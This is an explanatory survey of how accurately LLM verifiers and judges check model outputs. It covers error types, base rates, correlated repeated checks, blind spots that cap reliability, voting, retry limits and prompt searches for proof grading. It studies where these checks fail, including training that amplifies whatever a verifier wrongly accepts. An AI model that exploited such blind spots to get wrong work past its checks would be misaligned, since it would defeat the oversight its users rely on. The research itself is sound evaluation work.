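# Limits of verifier accuracy in checking LLM outputs: prompts, procedures, models and the tests that measure them

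## What a verifier does and what counts as its error

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its answers, software and proofs are sometimes wrong, and a wrong one often looks much like a right one. Developers therefore use a model or an ordinary program to judge whether the output is correct. This second program is called the verifier, and the model that produced the output is called the generator. One model can be both. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as the ability to determine the quality or correctness of a solution.

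Verifiers make mistakes too. The practical question is how many of these mistakes better prompts, stricter checking or more capable models can remove, and whether some would remain even with all three.

### Who checks what

The simplest verifiers are programs. Some compare a final answer with a stored correct answer, and others run code against a set of tests. Other verifiers are LLMs instructed to judge, and many papers call these LLM judges. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four verifiers: an exact string comparison, a tool that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, a test runner for code, and a small LLM that is given the question, the correct answer and the proposed answer and outputs yes or no.

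A verifier may check only the final result or check each step of the reasoning. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call these outcome verification and process verification. The choice matters because an outcome verifier will pass a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning.

Those four verifiers all had a right answer or a set of tests. Often a verifier has neither. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested both situations on competition mathematics. In their "Full" setting, the verifier receives the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme. In the "Blind" setting, it receives only the problem and the proof. A verifier has to work in the Blind setting when it checks an LLM's answer to a question that nobody has answered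 yet.

A verifier without a reference can still be useful, because checking is sometimes much easier than solving. For example, multiplying two proposed factors takes a moment, even when finding them may take years. But checking is not always easier. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage* that a proposed answer about a medical image gives the verifier a hypothesis but no new evidence, so it may have to read the image again, with the same chance of misreading it.

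Verifiers have four main uses. The first and most direct is choosing which of a generator's several attempts at a task to keep. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, compared verifiers on five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. At least one attempt had succeeded on 86 of the tasks, but the verifiers ranked a successful attempt first on only 74 to 80, a shortfall of 6 to 12 tasks. The second use is training, where the verdict serves as the generator's reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, observe that the standard training method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. The third is grading, both for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and for examinations, where Ospanov and colleagues had models award marks from 0 to 7. The fourth is supporting the review of finished work. The system that Sun, Chen and colleagues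 built lists claims, the checks it ran on each and the evidence it found, so that a person can audit the verdict.

### Two kinds of mistake

A verifier can make two kinds of error: passing an incorrect output, called a wrongful acceptance, and failing a correct one, called a wrongful rejection. The rate of each error varies between verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

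The usual names for these mistakes, "false positive" and "false negative", are ambiguous because the positive case differs between papers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, treat a correct response as the positive, as do Gupta and Joshi, so their false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepted. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, treat an error as the positive, so a flawed proof that the verifier accepts is their false negative. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of checking financial statements, also treats an error as the positive, so a false positive there is an error-free statement that the verifier flagged. A "false positive rate" can therefore measure either how often a verifier accepts wrong outputs or how often it rejects correct ones.

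Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It averages the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. Swapping the labels swaps these two terms, so the score stays the same. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, however few wrong outputs the test contains.

When violations are rare, a judge that misses more of them can still have the higher plain accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges checking for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of the items are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless items, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because nearly everything in the set is harmless, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Their argument is only about comparing models by how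 often each misbehaves. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, but a hospital that filters medical answers may care far more about accepting a bad answer than rejecting a good one.

Papers also report verifier accuracy on different scales. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs. They rescaled balanced accuracy so that always giving the same verdict scores 0 and perfect verdicts score 100. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1, which is a balanced accuracy of 81%.

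### The same verifier on two piles of outputs

Even balanced accuracy doesn't show how far a user can trust the accepted outputs. That depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that were wrong to begin with. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of wrong outputs and accepts 95% of right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and it checks 1,000 outputs.

| | 10% of outputs wrong | 90% of outputs wrong |
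|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 90 | 810 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 1.2% | 49% |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 33% | 0.6% |

When one output in ten is wrong, the verifier accepts 865 of 1,000 outputs, and only 10 of those are wrong. It rejects the other 135, a third of them mistakenly. If the generator is working on problems far beyond its ability and gets nine in ten wrong, about half of the outputs the verifier accepts are wrong, even though its error rates on correct and incorrect outputs haven't changed.

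The rejection rate is also a poor estimate of the error rate. In the first pile the verifier rejects 13.5% of outputs when 10% are wrong, and in the second it rejects 81.5% when 90% are wrong. The true gap between the piles is 80 points, but the measured gap is 68. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the share of wrong outputs rejected plus the share of correct outputs accepted, minus one, which here is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85.

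The example holds the verifier's two rates fixed while the outputs change, but in practice the rates change too. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers have more trouble spotting the errors of strong generators than those of weak ones, so a rate measured on one generator's outputs may not hold for another's.

### Where an observed error can come from

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts the test treats as correct. If the verifier passes an output that the test labels as wrong, the observed error is only a mismatch between verdict and label, and it could have any of six different causes.

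A verifier's error may be due to chance. LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so repeating the same call can give a different verdict. Self-consistency measures how often the verdict stays the same. Naik and colleagues asked about each proof three times and counted the proofs on which all three verdicts agreed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small, older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the figure probably overstates how much verdicts vary by chance alone on ordinary material. High self-consistency does not prove accuracy, because a verifier can make the same mistake every time.

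A poor prompt may also cause a verifier's errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdict more than chance variation does. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rephrasing the prompt lowered agreement from 0.89 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The verifier may also have lacked the evidence it needed. Sun and colleagues note that the record of work by an agent (an LLM that uses tools and takes actions) may leave out the final state of the files, so a verifier that reads only the record judges only what the agent wrote down. *FinVerBench* had three items whose planted error was in a field the verifier could not see. It relabelled them "not enough information" and dropped them from the yes-or-no scores.

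Sometimes a verifier has all the information it needs and still cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's skill at verifying generally rises with its skill at solving the same kind of problem, though the pattern varies with difficulty. When models gave wrong answers about medical images, Jin and colleagues had them answer again without seeing the first attempt. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

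The question itself may be unclear. Two experts who marked the same 48 olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues gave identical marks on 58% and came within one point on 85%. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give way under argument, a small overlap of 30 items showed two human annotators agreeing with each other about as weakly as they agreed with the LLM judge. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates a judge's uncertainty about what experts would say from real disagreement among the experts. Collecting more expert labels reduces that uncertainty but not the disagreement.

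Last, the reference label may be wrong, in which case the verifier was right and the score counts it as an error.

If "verifier" means the model together with its instructions, errors caused by chance variation, a poor prompt or too little ability are the verifier's own. Missing evidence is the responsibility of whoever decided what to show the verifier, although a verifier that can answer "not verified" need not give a wrong verdict when evidence is missing. Unclear questions and wrong labels are faults in the test. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a mainly conceptual paper, describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own unit tests but failed in use because the model under examination had given it the wrong subproblems.

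These cases look alike from the outside, so separating them takes deliberate work. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tried to separate them for verdicts that flipped when a safety judge's rules were reworded. Depending on the model, 53–72% of the flips could be explained by an ambiguous item or by new wording that was only nearly equivalent to the old. Another 18–43% occurred on clear items under wording certified as equivalent, which makes them hard to attribute to anything but the judge.

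### Checking procedure and measurement protocol

"Stricter evaluation" can refer to the checking procedure or the measurement protocol. The checking procedure is how the verifier reaches its verdicts, including the number of calls, the voting rule, the tools and the evidence, so tightening it changes what the verifier does. The measurement protocol is how researchers score those verdicts, including which items they use, whose reference labels they rely on, how they audit those labels and which statistics they compute. Tightening it changes only what researchers know about the verifier.

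Naik and colleagues varied both the checking procedure and the standard for a correct proof in one paper. When they replaced a loose grading prompt with one that required a strict step-by-step check, the models rejected many more correct proofs. They also scored the verdicts under two cut-offs, one that counts a proof as correct only if human graders gave it 7 out of 7, and another that also accepts a 6. Lowering the cut-off can turn a wrongful acceptance into a correct one without changing any verdict.

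Small protocol choices can also change a verifier's measured accuracy. When a verifier's reply is unusable, for instance because it ran out of space, Zhou and colleagues score it as half an acceptance, while Yin and colleagues give it no credit. *JudgeSense* describes a test that placed the correct candidate first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would have been right every time.

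A careful protocol also tests the checking program itself. Before scoring any model, Yin and colleagues ran each benchmark's own checking program on every case, ran it again to see whether the decision held, and altered its checks one at a time to confirm that each change would alter the verdict on some case. They lost 45 of their 267 tasks to confirmed defects in those programs, 35 of them because a program counted skipped tests as passes. Another safeguard is adjudication, a fresh expert decision on the items where verifier and label disagree, or on a sample of all items. Sampling all items can also catch cases where the verifier agrees with a wrong label.

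### Residual error and error floors

Residual error is the error that remains after trying a stated set of improvements. An error floor is a stronger idea. It is a level above zero at which error stops falling even as a stated kind of effort increases. One possible cause of a floor is a blind spot, a class of wrong outputs that a verifier, or a family of verifiers, always accepts.

The word "stated" matters in both definitions because a floor under one kind of effort may not hold under another. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, a mid-sized open model, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, it found errors in 108 of them. Twelve different prompts together caught all but 3, though someone who had only repeated the strictest prompt ten more times might have concluded that the other 32 were beyond the model. Some of the twelve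 prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A claim about a floor has to count both kinds of mistake, because otherwise a verifier could pass the test by rejecting everything.

Errors in the test can also limit a verifier's measured accuracy. If 3% of the reference labels are wrong, a verifier that never errs will still show a 3% error rate, and it can score higher only by learning to reproduce the wrong labels.

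## Mathematical models of when checking stops helping

A developer whose verifier makes mistakes can run it again, or add another verifier, and keep only the outputs that pass every check. Whether the error rate keeps falling with more checks depends largely on whether the checks are wrong about the same outputs. Several papers model this mathematically, and only some of their models have a floor below which more checks can't reduce the error rate.

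### Independent checks

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that an output is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An 80% chance, for example, is odds of 4. If a verifier accepts a share β of correct outputs and a share α of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by β/α. The verifier in the earlier table accepted 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, which gives a factor of 9.5. When one output in ten is wrong, acceptance by this verifier raises the odds from 9 to 85.5.

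*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) extends this to a series of checks. If the checks make their mistakes independently, each one multiplies the odds by β/α again. The log-odds therefore rise by ln(β/α) with each check, and the error rate falls exponentially. Aksu's example starts with a generator that is right 55% of the time and a verifier that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, a factor of 4. The error among accepted outputs falls from 45% to 17% after one check, 4.9% after two, 1.3% after three and 0.08% after five. Only about a third of correct outputs survive all five checks (0.8⁵), so the generator has to make more attempts. It still needs far fewer than a majority vote among its own answers, which Aksu estimates would take about 1,400 answers to get the error down to 0.1%.

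Independence here means that a wrong output that has passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong output to pass the second. This condition fails whenever some wrong outputs are more convincing than others.

### Checks that share their mistakes

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) drops the assumption by giving each wrong output its own α. This α might be near 0 for an obvious slip and near 1 for a subtle error. Repeated verdicts on one output are still independent draws, but they all use that output's α.

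Suppose for now that the verifier never rejects a correct output. A wrong output passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of all wrong outputs that pass is the average of αᵏ, written E[αᵏ]. If ℓ₀ is the log-odds before any check, the log-odds after k checks are

ℓₖ = ℓ₀ − ln E[αᵏ]

When every wrong output has the same α, the result is Aksu's straight line. When α varies across wrong outputs, the line bends downwards after the first check, and each further check adds less than the one before.

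For example, suppose that 750 of 1,000 wrong outputs have an α of 0.1 and the other 250 have an α of 0.9. The first check passes 75 of the first group and 225 of the second, 300 in all, so it catches 70% of the errors. But three quarters of the remaining errors now have an α of 0.9, so the second check passes 210 of the 300, and the third passes 183 of the 210. Three independent checks that each passed 30% of errors would have left only 27. Later checks catch a smaller share because they see only the errors that passed every earlier check, not because the verifier has become worse. Han calls this survivorship.

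How fast the error falls in the long run depends on how many wrong outputs have an α close to 1. Han models α with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a parameter, b, that sets how quickly the distribution thins out near 1. The error then shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, a polynomial decay that is far slower than exponential decay.

In Han's worked case, half the outputs are right to begin with, the average α is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means the verdicts are independent, and 1 means the second always repeats the first.) These values make b about 1.63.

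| Checks passed | Accepted outputs that are right, if checks are independent | Accepted outputs that are right, with correlation 0.3 | True error as a multiple of the predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 |

The two columns agree on the first row, so a developer who measures the verifier once and extrapolates won't see that they differ later. By Han's formula, it takes 15 checks to reach 99% and about 65 to reach 99.9%, whereas independent checks would need four and six.

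Correlation makes extra checks less useful, but the error in this table still goes to zero, so enough checks would reach any target.

Han tested the model only on synthetic data. The model was fitted to eight simulated verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated wrong outputs, and it predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, against a true 95.3%. This confirms that the fitting method can recover numbers Han put into the simulation, but not that a real verifier's α follows a beta distribution.

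### How a blind spot sets a ceiling

Wrong outputs with an α of exactly 1 form a blind spot, because no number of repeats removes them. If they make up a share w of all wrong outputs, E[αᵏ] falls towards a floor of w as k increases.

Counting outputs gives the ceiling directly. Start with 1,000 outputs, half of them right, and let 5% of the wrong ones be in the blind spot. After any number of checks, the 500 right outputs are still there, and so are 25 wrong ones. At most 500 out of 525 accepted outputs can be right, or 95.2%. In general, if a share p of outputs is right at the start, reliability cannot pass

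p / (p + (1 − p)w)

The same blind spot limits reliability much more when the generator is often wrong. A 5% blind spot caps reliability at 99.4% if 90% of outputs are right before checking, but at 69% if only 10% are.

With a 5% blind spot, the whole series of checks can improve the odds by at most a factor of 20. Three of Aksu's independent checks would improve them by a factor of 64.

The size of the blind spot depends on what varies between repeated checks. If a developer removes all randomness from a verifier, so that it always gives the same verdict on the same output, every α is either 0 or 1. Any output that passes once then passes every time, and the developer in the table stays at 76.9%. Restoring the randomness, or rewording the prompt between calls, may lower some of those 1s. An output with an α of 0.97 is strictly outside the blind spot, although telling 0.97 from 1 takes many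 repeated verdicts.

### When more checks do harm

Real verifiers also reject some correct outputs, so extra checks can lower reliability rather than just fail to improve it. Han's fuller model gives each correct output its own chance β of passing a check, so the log-odds after k checks become ℓ₀ + ln E[βᵏ] − ln E[αᵏ]. Reliability falls when a check removes a larger share of the remaining correct outputs than of the remaining wrong ones.

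Han gives the example of a verifier that accepts, on average, 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, with both rates varying between outputs. The counts below come from applying Han's formulas to 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong outputs.

| Checks | Correct outputs left | Wrong outputs left | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
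| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks and then drops. After twenty checks, it is lower than after one, and the verifier has rejected nearly all the correct outputs. If the checks were independent, the same verifier would have exceeded 99.9% reliability by the tenth check.

The cause is the difference between the two distributions at high β. In this example, most correct outputs have a β around 0.7 and very few are almost certain to pass, so each check rejects many of them. A small group of wrong outputs, however, is almost certain to pass. The early checks remove the easy errors, and later checks remove mostly correct outputs. A verifier can therefore be better than chance on average, and worth using once, but still make the results worse when a developer requires twenty passes in a row.

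Han chose both distributions, so the example proves only that the reversal is possible. Han cites, as real-world support, a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that LLMs asked to correct their own reasoning can make it worse. That is weak evidence for this mechanism, because revising an answer is a different procedure from accepting or rejecting it.

### Voting instead of unanimity

A majority vote avoids some of this loss because one mistaken rejection is no longer enough to reject a correct output. If the voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's error rate falls exponentially with the number of voters, much as it does with independent checks. Here too, the exponential decline no longer holds when voters share mistakes.

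Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a floor for a group of models that answer yes-or-no questions. In their model, known as a Gaussian copula, each LLM has a hidden score on each question. Part of the score is common to all the LLMs and reflects how hard the question is for everyone. The rest is the LLM's own. An LLM errs when its score falls below a cut-off. If every LLM has the same error rate ε, and the hidden scores of any two have correlation ρ, then the error of an unlimited group settles at

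Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With many models the individual parts of the scores cancel out, and only the common part is left. On most questions it leaves the majority right. On the hardest ones it pushes more than half of the models below the cut-off, and extra models then only enlarge the wrong majority. If each model errs 20% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the floor is 12.8%. If ρ is 0.1, it is 0.4%. The theorem covers the best possible way of combining the answers, so a cleverer rule than majority voting would not help.

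Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to answers from 12 LLMs, which they asked to judge, as a verifier would, whether proposed answers to medical examination questions were correct. The average ρ was 0.55. The fitted copula reproduced how often the models erred together, including how often several erred on the same question. The best group had five models and an error of 16.3%, while the most accurate single model had an error of 16.9% in one of the runs. Larger groups did worse, but this does not test the theorem, because the combining rule has to be estimated from data. With 12 models there are 4,096 possible patterns of answers, and most of them have too few examples.

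The floor also exists partly because the model assumes a normal distribution. A normal variable can take any value, however low, so there are always some questions that the majority gets wrong. Aksu proves more generally that the floor is the probability that shared circumstances push the voters' accuracy below one half. If this never happens, the vote still converges on the truth, but correlation slows it down.

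A single correlation figure may not be enough to locate the floor. If three verifiers each miss half of the wrong outputs, and no two verifiers' misses are correlated, all three might miss the same output a quarter of the time or never. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails at once. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, while a Gaussian copula with a single common factor predicted 2.1% and one fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, and a wrong reference answer would also make every model appear to fail. In addition, the models were solving problems rather than judging solutions. Still, the mismatch grew with the number of models, so a formula that fits 12 models well could be too optimistic for a much larger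 group.

Voting can also make a verifier more lenient. Suppose that most wrong outputs pass three calls out of four. A single call will sometimes reject them, but a majority vote over many calls almost never will. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that taking more votes lowers the reliability of accepted outputs exactly when it raises the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In one of the paper's examples, where 40% of outputs are correct, moving from one call to a majority vote over many calls cuts reliability from 56% to 50%.

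Iyengar then applied the condition to real verdicts from eight LLM judges, picking a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and final accuracy hardly changed. With the same judges on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter and final accuracy rose by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

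### Trying again until something passes

All of this concerns repeated checks of one output. A developer can instead keep the check fixed and have the generator try again until an output passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that a weak model could not match a strong one this way, however many attempts it made, unless the verifier was perfect. Some people had hoped that year that enough attempts would close the gap.

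Their argument is short. On any one task, every attempt has the same chance of being correct and accepted, and the same chance of being wrong and accepted. Whichever attempt passes first, the chance that it is right is therefore the same. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, and do nothing for the accuracy of what passes. Iyengar puts this in a formula. If each attempt is right with probability p, let s = βp + α(1 − p) be the chance that an attempt passes. The chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts is

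(βp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Suppose a generator writes a correct program 30% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator retries until a program passes, it succeeds 30% of the time with one attempt and 73% with up to five. With unlimited attempts it succeeds 81% of the time, because 19% of passing programs are wrong.

By Iyengar's formula, when a system retries until something passes, rejecting correct answers lowers precision as well as throughput. This contradicts Han's remark that such rejections "cost throughput, not precision". If the tests in this example rejected half of the correct programs, the ceiling would drop from 81% to 68%, since each rejection gives a wrong program another chance to pass first.

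Retrying works less well across many tasks, because the easy tasks finish early. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the HumanEval programming exercises. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests catch three quarters of wrong programs. Each new attempt follows a rejection, and the share of passing programs that are right falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third. This is survivorship again, but here the survivors are hard tasks. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is not worth making.

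They also tested the claim on real code, using the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any model as long as the verifier accepts some wrong answers. If a formal proof checker works as intended, its α is 0 and there is no ceiling.

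Stroebl and colleagues report that the passing programs of weak models are more often wrong. Iyengar, using the same data, finds that the wrong programs of strong models pass more often. For GPT-4o, 31% of wrong programs pass, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model. Both findings hold because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so they make up a smaller share of its passing programs even though they pass more often.

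### What the floor belongs to

Han's ceiling applies to repeated calls to one verifier, or to verifiers that share a blind spot. A different sort of check can raise reliability above it. In the earlier example, 25 wrong outputs survived alongside 500 right ones. If a test suite accepted all the right outputs and caught 20 of those 25, reliability would rise from 95.2% to 99.0%, which no number of repeats could have achieved. If it missed the same 25, it would add nothing. Han therefore recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence, but acknowledges that a mathematical model with one α per output cannot properly describe a mixture of verifiers. Each family would need its own α for every output, and Han leaves that theory for later work.

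A second limit comes from the evidence. Aksu proves that no series of checks that all read the same evidence can beat the best possible decision based on that evidence, even if the checks use models from different families. If an agent's record omits the final state of the files, for example, a verifier that reads only the record may be unable to tell whether the agent succeeded. By contrast, the text of a complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to decide whether the proof is valid, so Aksu's theorem does not rule out perfect accuracy, and any errors come from the verifier's ability or its procedure.

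Han defines the spread of α over the mistakes of one generator, so changing the generator changes the spread and may also change the ceiling. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how much the average can change. With GPT-4o mini as a fixed verifier on school mathematics, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 12% for the smallest generator they tried to 55% for one with 14 billion parameters. On harder mathematics, replacing that verifier with stronger ones cut the share from 42% to between 5% and 9%. One of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so part of its improvement came from rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones.

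Rajput and colleagues call these shares blind spots, but here the term covers only errors that pass every time. They took one verdict per answer, which cannot separate such an error from one that passes half the time. Their figures therefore estimate the average α, while the ceiling depends on how many errors have an α of 1. They also derive a floor on the error rate of a generator that learns only from its rejected outputs. Errors that the verifier accepts never enter the training data, so in theory the final error rate settles near the share of outputs that were wrong and accepted at the start. They confirmed this only in a simulation, because training made the generator worse in their real runs and those runs could not test the floor.

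These theorems take as given the correlation between mistakes, which only experiments on real judges can measure. Han wrote in July 2026 that nobody was known to have measured it for a series of checks on a real generator's errors. Iyengar's data, from a paper published three months later, give a rough idea of how large the problem could be. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third passed at least six of the eight judges.

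## Experiments that change the prompt

The mathematics above applies to a verifier with fixed error rates. Developers can try to change those rates, most easily by editing the prompt.

A prompt can lower one error rate just by raising the other. Suppose a verifier implicitly rates how suspicious each proof looks and rejects any proof rated above a threshold. Stricter instructions lower the threshold, so the verifier rejects more flawed proofs and more sound ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

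### Six models and three prompts

Naik and colleagues published the most detailed experiment of this kind in April 2026. They used IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, three collections of olympiad-level proofs written by LLMs and graded by human experts. The verifiers were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time, and four smaller open models: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. Each verifier saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution.

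Each model was run with three prompts. One contains little more than a request for a verdict with reasons. Another, called GIMO, tells the model to check each step strictly. The third sets out a seven-point marking scale.

Averaged over the prompts and collections, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models scored lower than the large ones mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 points on average. The two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

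The strict prompt brought wrongful acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also cut balanced accuracy, by as much as 27.3 points for GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. If wrongful acceptances did not rise, the share of correct proofs that GPT-5.2 rejected must therefore have risen by more than 54 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier working step by step may flag a local gap that the proof's overall structure resolves.

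### Searching for prompts that find the errors

A small model might accept a flawed proof because it cannot detect the flaw, or because the prompt does not lead it to look for one. Naik and colleagues read GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes and found two common patterns. In one, the model repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved the proof. In the other, it detected that an argument was missing, supplied its own, and approved the proof.

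An automated search tested how many flaws GPT-OSS-120B could find in 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini, another OpenAI model, first used the reference solution and marking scheme to write a note on the error in each flawed proof. Claude Code, a coding agent, then wrote and revised prompts, aiming for a set in which at least one prompt would lead GPT-OSS-120B to each error. GPT-OSS-120B had to name the error described in the note, not just reject the proof.

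The search produced the twelve prompts mentioned earlier, which together found 137 of the 140 errors, while the strictest one alone found 108. Because the model tends to repair proofs, one of the twelve tells it to try to repair the proof and to rule it incorrect if it needs repairs. The prompts also differ greatly in their verdicts, and two of them disagreed on 51% of the proofs.

This is good evidence that GPT-OSS-120B could recognise most of the errors it had been missing. But 137 is probably too high, because the search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs used for the count. Claude Code was instructed to keep the prompts general, yet one warns about lemmas on splitting a tree by removing an edge and gives a counterexample, which seems to come from a particular proof. Using twelve prompts also gives the model twelve attempts at each proof. Since its verdicts vary from call to call,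 running the strictest prompt twelve times might have produced some of the rise from 108 to 137, but Naik and colleagues do not report that comparison for this count.

The notes are another weak point, because a model wrote them and the researchers inspected only 15 of the 140. Even if all 15 were right, up to 18% of the notes (about 25) could be wrong, at a 95% confidence level. GPT-OSS-120B then decided whether its own finding matched the note.

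The prompts were only partly effective with other models. With the same twelve prompts, Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in 90 of the 140 flawed proofs, and about 85% of the errors it reported matched the notes.

### From a catch to a verdict

The count of 137 includes every case in which at least one of the twelve prompts found the error, which is easy to score afterwards on flawed proofs. The same prompts also produce false alarms on correct proofs, so a developer checking a new proof doesn't know which prompt's result to trust.

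Rejecting a proof whenever the verifier rejects it under any one of the prompts would not work well. On the full IMO-GradingBench collection of 1,000 proofs, the verifier rejected 37.3% of correct proofs under the harshest prompt alone, so the combined rule would reject at least as many. Even if the rule caught every flawed proof, its balanced accuracy could not exceed about 81%.

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search that rewarded balanced accuracy instead of errors found. The resulting verifier makes twelve calls per proof. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts that check, for example, whether the proof meets the conditions of each theorem it cites. The verifier accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it, so up to four calls can wrongly reject a correct proof without changing the verdict.

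The prompts' wording changed along with the voting rule. The strictest prompt in the first search told the model to reject a proof over "any doubt about any step". The corresponding prompt in the second set allowed small gaps that a reader could easily fill, and told the model to reject a proof only for a specific flaw that could not be fixed. Another prompt was lenient about computations in geometry and strict about missing cases in number theory.

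On ProofBench, this procedure raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5%, with the best of the three original prompts, to 85.2%. Its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search used only GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and drew its 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so this gain, with a different model and different proofs, is more convincing than the count of 137. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with this procedure accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. Both error rates fell, which a change in strictness alone could not have achieved.

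Two comparisons show that the gain came from asking separate and different questions, not merely from a longer list of criteria or more votes. When the researchers merged all the prompts into one long prompt and asked once, the verifier did about as well as with one of the original prompts. When they repeated the best single prompt twelve times and chose the best voting threshold afterwards, the verifier still did worse than with the mixed set. The repeated calls shared too many of their mistakes, as the models of correlated checks would predict.

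### The mark that separates correct from incorrect

All these figures depend on the cut-off the researchers chose for what counts as correct. On the two collections marked out of 7, they used the stricter of the cut-offs described earlier, which counts only full marks as correct. The general grading prompt includes the same cut-off, instructing the model to estimate the mark and reject anything below 7, so part of the gain may come from stating the test's standard more clearly.

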